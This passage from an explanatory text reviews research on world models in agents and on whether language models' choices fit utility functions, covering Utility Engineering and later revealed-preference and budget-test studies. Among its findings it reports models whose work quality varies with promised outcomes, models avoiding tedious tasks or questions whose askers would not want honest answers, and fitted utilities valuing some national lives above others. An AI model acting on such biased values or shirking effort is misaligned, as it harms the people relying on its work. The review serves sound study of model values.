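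Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's goal, whereas Richens and colleagues take the goal as given and infer the agent's world model. An observer can also use Savage's theorem to attribute beliefs to an agent, but those beliefs may be unrelated to the real environment, and the observer might even fit beliefs to an agent that acts at random.

Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller must be deterministic. Its proponents conclude that anything that controls a system must be a model of it, but they count the policy itself as the model, even if it prescribes the same action in every state. By that standard the twitching robot would contain a model of the world, though it fails the newer test because it twitches whatever we tell it to do.

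*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that for deterministic agents, choices between just two sequences of steps are enough. The theorem also holds if the agent can't see which state it is in, because the goals still refer to the hidden states and have no deadline. After choosing its first move, the agent can wander at random until it has pressed the right button in the right state often enough, and it may succeed without knowing it. It needs to know $p$ only to choose the better bet. If the goals referred only to what it could observe, it might not need to know $p$ at all.

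Two other papers are about what an agent's internal state must contain. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent that does well on average across certain families of prediction tasks must have internal states that predict the results of its actions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told which task or environment it faces. It has to work this out from experience, so its memory must hold the relevant information about the world.

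None of these theorems requires the agent to plan. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it. An enormous lookup table with an entry for every instruction and every history could meet their conditions, although whoever filled it in would need to know how the environment works. The theorems also don't show that the agent wants anything, since the experimenters supply all the goals.

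## Language models whose choices fit a utility function

Researchers have also asked whether large language models already rank outcomes consistently without being assigned a goal. The latest results are mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that the more capable ones contradict themselves less often. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) found a lot of incoherence even in the best models, and no clear improvement with size. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) predicted 94.4% of seven models' choices from fitted utilities, but the models did no better work when promised outcomes they had ranked highly.

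All three build on *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models have coherent value systems and that these become more coherent as models grow.

### Fitting numbers to choices

Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They tested 23 models, 18 of them open-source.

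The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues fitted each model's utilities to only 8,965 of them, about 7%. They picked the first pairs at random, then concentrated on pairs that seemed close in utility and on outcomes they had compared least often.

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, which no fixed ranking can explain. They therefore used a *random utility model*, in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies from one choice to the next. It follows a normal distribution with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$, and whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment wins. If $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that $x$ beats $y$ is

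$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right).$$

If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1/2, the language model should choose the first outcome $\Phi(1)\approx84\%$ of the time. A computer adjusts the 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted percentages are close to the observed ones.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit on randomly chosen pairs of outcomes that they hadn't used for fitting. They measured accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model usually chose the outcome with the higher mean. They report an accuracy of 92.0% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.76).

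### Why the fit could have failed

A utility function over histories, such as the indicator utility, would fit any consistent set of answers. The fit here is more constrained because each outcome must have the same mean and variance in every pair. The 1,000 fitted means and variances must fit the answers to 8,965 pairs and then predict the answers to others.

Even a constant utility function can be tested in this setting, because it implies that each outcome is chosen about half the time. A model that always picks the fall in poverty over the kayak refutes it. The formula also gives $x$ more than a 50% chance of being chosen over $y$ exactly when $m_x>m_y$. Apart from sampling error, a model's usual choices should therefore never form a cycle, such as $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$.

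Checking for cycles among three outcomes (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) is a weak test by itself, because random choices avoid a cycle in 75% of triples. Testing whether a fitted utility function predicts unseen choices is harder to pass, since it should predict only about 50% of random choices.

To see how fine a ranking these scores imply, imagine a chooser who sorts the outcomes into grades, with the same number of outcomes in each. Given two outcomes, the chooser always takes the one with the better grade, and tosses a coin if the grades are the same.

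| Chooser | Unseen choices predicted | Circular triples |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every pair | 50% | 25% |
| Uses two grades | 75% | 6% |
| Uses six grades | 92% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | About 2.5% |
| Follows an exact ranking | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4o's choices are far more predictable than random ones, but a chooser that sorted options into only six grades would be just as predictable. Many random pairs are as lopsided as the kayak and the asteroid, so a rough ranking is enough to predict most choices.

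Mazeika and colleagues report that circles become much rarer as models grow, occurring in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest. GPT-4o's 2.5% comes from their printed figure of −1.61, on a scale their graph labels as a base-10 logarithm. On the same scale, their simulated coin-tosser has circles in about 33% of triples, more than the 25% expected in theory. The difference may come from how they handled ties, which are common in 20 tosses, so their rates may not be exactly comparable with the others in the table.

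If GPT-4o's rate held for all 20.7 million triples, about half a million would be circular. A single circular triple would be enough to refute an exact ranking without ties. The evidence therefore supports a noisy approximation to a utility function, which is still a substantial finding because the experiment didn't guarantee that even an approximation would fit.

### Lotteries and internal representations

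A model's ranking of outcomes that are sure to happen doesn't show that it maximises *expected* utility. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and fitted a utility to each in the same way. If the model maximises expected utility, a lottery's utility should equal the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a lottery with a 50% chance of each of two prizes, with utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, should have a utility of 0.5.

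The average error fell as models became more capable (a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU scores). The trend was weaker (−0.68) when models had to judge the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by the model's own probabilities.

This test requires an agent to choose more consistently when the difference in utility is larger. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't require this, so an agent could satisfy all of them and still fail the test. Their theorem gets the spacing between utilities from choices between lotteries, while the random utility model gets it from how consistently the language model picks one outcome over another.

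For some of the models, Mazeika and colleagues also trained a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. In the smallest model, the formula predicted choices little better than chance, but in larger ones it did nearly as well as the fitted utilities. This makes it less likely that the utility function exists only in the observer's description. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its choices, so the result doesn't show that the model uses these utilities to choose.

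### Better versions of the same outcome

The unseen pairs in these experiments come from the same 500 descriptions as the pairs used for fitting. Ajayi and colleagues created better and worse versions of existing outcomes to test whether a model's ranking extends to new ones. Suppose A is a country whose citizens may criticise the government in private, and A+ is one where they may also do so in print. If a model chooses A over an unrelated outcome B, and A+ over A, it should choose A+ over B.

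They had an AI model write the variations, checked them, and kept 100 outcomes with seven versions each. They then compared every version with the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, which produced 3,000 series of seven win rates for each model. Within a series, the win rate should never fall as the outcome gets better, but on average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the series met this condition. When two versions of an outcome appeared side by side, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could usually tell which was better.

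The pass rate can be low even if predictions of individual choices are accurate. If each of the six steps in a series independently had a 92% chance of not falling, only 61% of series would pass. A single drop from 10 wins in 20 to 9 in 20 makes a series fail. Ajayi and colleagues accept that the test is strict, and report that 77% of series had a statistically significant upward trend.

In another way, the test is too easy, because a series that stays at 0% or 100% also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of series with a significant upward trend, 58%. Its average win rates hardly changed from one version to the next. Some of its success may therefore come from comparisons so lopsided that improving the outcome made no difference.

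Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, they found no steady improvement with size. Reasoning before answering made a bigger difference:

| Model | Series that pass, reasoning off | Series that pass, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Three models from one family are weak evidence against a trend across 23 models. Developers also often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this training may make a model more coherent. But the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of the time, slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

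### The habit of answering "A"

Some models tend to give the same letter even when the options are swapped. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between \$3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they offered \$10,000, and the car when they offered \$1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent between the car and \$3,000, and that it expresses indifference by answering "A" when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders counts these answers as a 50–50 split. They found that averaging helped the fitted utilities predict unseen choices better across a wide range of models.

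That improvement shows that the habit hides a ranking, but it doesn't show that the model is exactly indifferent whenever the habit determines its answer. GPT-4o might slightly prefer the car but have a stronger bias towards "A".

The model might also have a preferential gap of the kind Thornley described. The prompt doesn't allow "neither", so the experiment can't reveal a refusal to rank the options. Sums as far apart as \$1,000 and \$10,000 also can't distinguish a gap from indifference, though an offer of \$3,010 might.

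Wang and colleagues, by contrast, count a circle as incoherent even if a preference for one position caused it. When models chose between questions to answer, circles were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67). Among the 14 models without a strong position bias, the correlation was −0.60. In a second experiment, with tasks from various occupations, the correlation was only −0.25 among the 13 models without a strong bias, which could easily be due to chance.

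The disagreement is partly about when two outcomes count as the same. A model that always answers "A" is inconsistent if a car listed first and a car listed second are the same outcome, but it follows a consistent ranking if they are different outcomes. Most people would want a model to ignore the order, but that is a judgment about what should matter.

Mazeika and colleagues also varied the prompts by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, using labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and putting the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated. This is good evidence against the suspicion that the results depend on one particular prompt, at least for those two models.

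The prompt also calls the options "observations about the state of the world" without saying what the world is otherwise like, a problem that translation can't fix. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign a low utility to the observation that it has been. They found little sign of this in practice, but a low fitted utility could in principle reflect a belief as well as a value.

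### From answers to actions

Some of the fitted utilities would be alarming if models acted on them. GPT-4o's utilities imply that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But a model gives up nothing when it picks an answer, and answers to hypothetical questions may be a poor guide to behaviour.

Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence, still based only on what models say, that the utilities apply beyond forced choices. They asked open questions, such as which museum painting the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

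Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's utilities affect the quality of its work. They first fitted utilities for seven models in each of four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. In all 28 cases, the utilities predicted at least 88.9% of unseen choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking.

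Three AI judges compared the results without knowing what the prompt had promised. With ties excluded, they preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of doing better. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

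The fitted utilities could still be right if the models didn't believe the promise, since even a perfect utility maximiser would then have no reason to work harder. Another result counts against this explanation, because it shows that the models did respond to some promises. When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the judges preferred the work to unsponsored work only 40.5% of the time. But the researchers had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the models may have been reacting to the words without expecting any consequences.

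As Zhou and Ackerman note, Slama and colleagues found earlier in 2026 that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

Wang and colleagues avoid hypothetical rewards by making models carry out the task they choose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose asker probably wouldn't want an honest answer.

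These choices are more useful for prediction than answers about kayaks and asteroids, because they concern work that people give to models. They don't show that a single utility function governs both kinds of choice. Wang and colleagues point out that the labels they gave to questions and occupational tasks may only correlate with the features that caused the choices.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) makes a more direct comparison by fitting preferences to models' answers and using them to predict what the same models will do in the last round of various games. Because no rounds follow, an observer can't attribute a wrong prediction to the model planning ahead or discounting the future. The predictions differed from the results most consistently in how much money the models made for themselves. For the partner's payoff and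 the effect on the environment, the size of the gap depended on the game and the model.

### Language models as shoppers

Economists' budget tests can also check a language model for consistency. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test similar to the Dutch experiment discussed earlier. In each of 25 rounds, a model divides 100 points between two accounts, and the exchange rates between points and money vary from round to round. In another version, the model divides the points between itself and someone else.

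In the best-known early study, from 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, sharing and food. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people achieve in similar experiments. The Dutch adults averaged 0.88.

But a model can get a perfect score while ignoring the exchange rates. If it always puts 50 points in each account, its choices maximise the product of the two payouts, whatever the rates are. Any other fixed split maximises a suitably weighted product. A high score therefore needs to be read alongside evidence that the model changes its answer when the rates change.

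*Revealed Rationality* points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Their tests were demanding enough for their purposes, but experimenters can easily ask a language model to make far more choices than a person would tolerate, among many more goods.

Later studies have found less consistency. *Revealed Rationality* reports a 2025 experiment by Wen in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made it violate the generalised axiom substantially more often. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies six tests, including transitivity and continuity, to models' choices between risky investments. The choices were coherent with respect to risk and return, but also depended on economically irrelevant details. Attitudes to risk varied enough that different models would invest the same money differently.

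*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. It adds that the classical theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, whereas in these experiments the prompt replaces the budget and the generated text replaces the basket of goods. An experimenter who compares a model's choices when prompted to act as an economist with its choices when prompted to act as a biotechnology expert must first decide whether to treat them as the choices of one agent or two.
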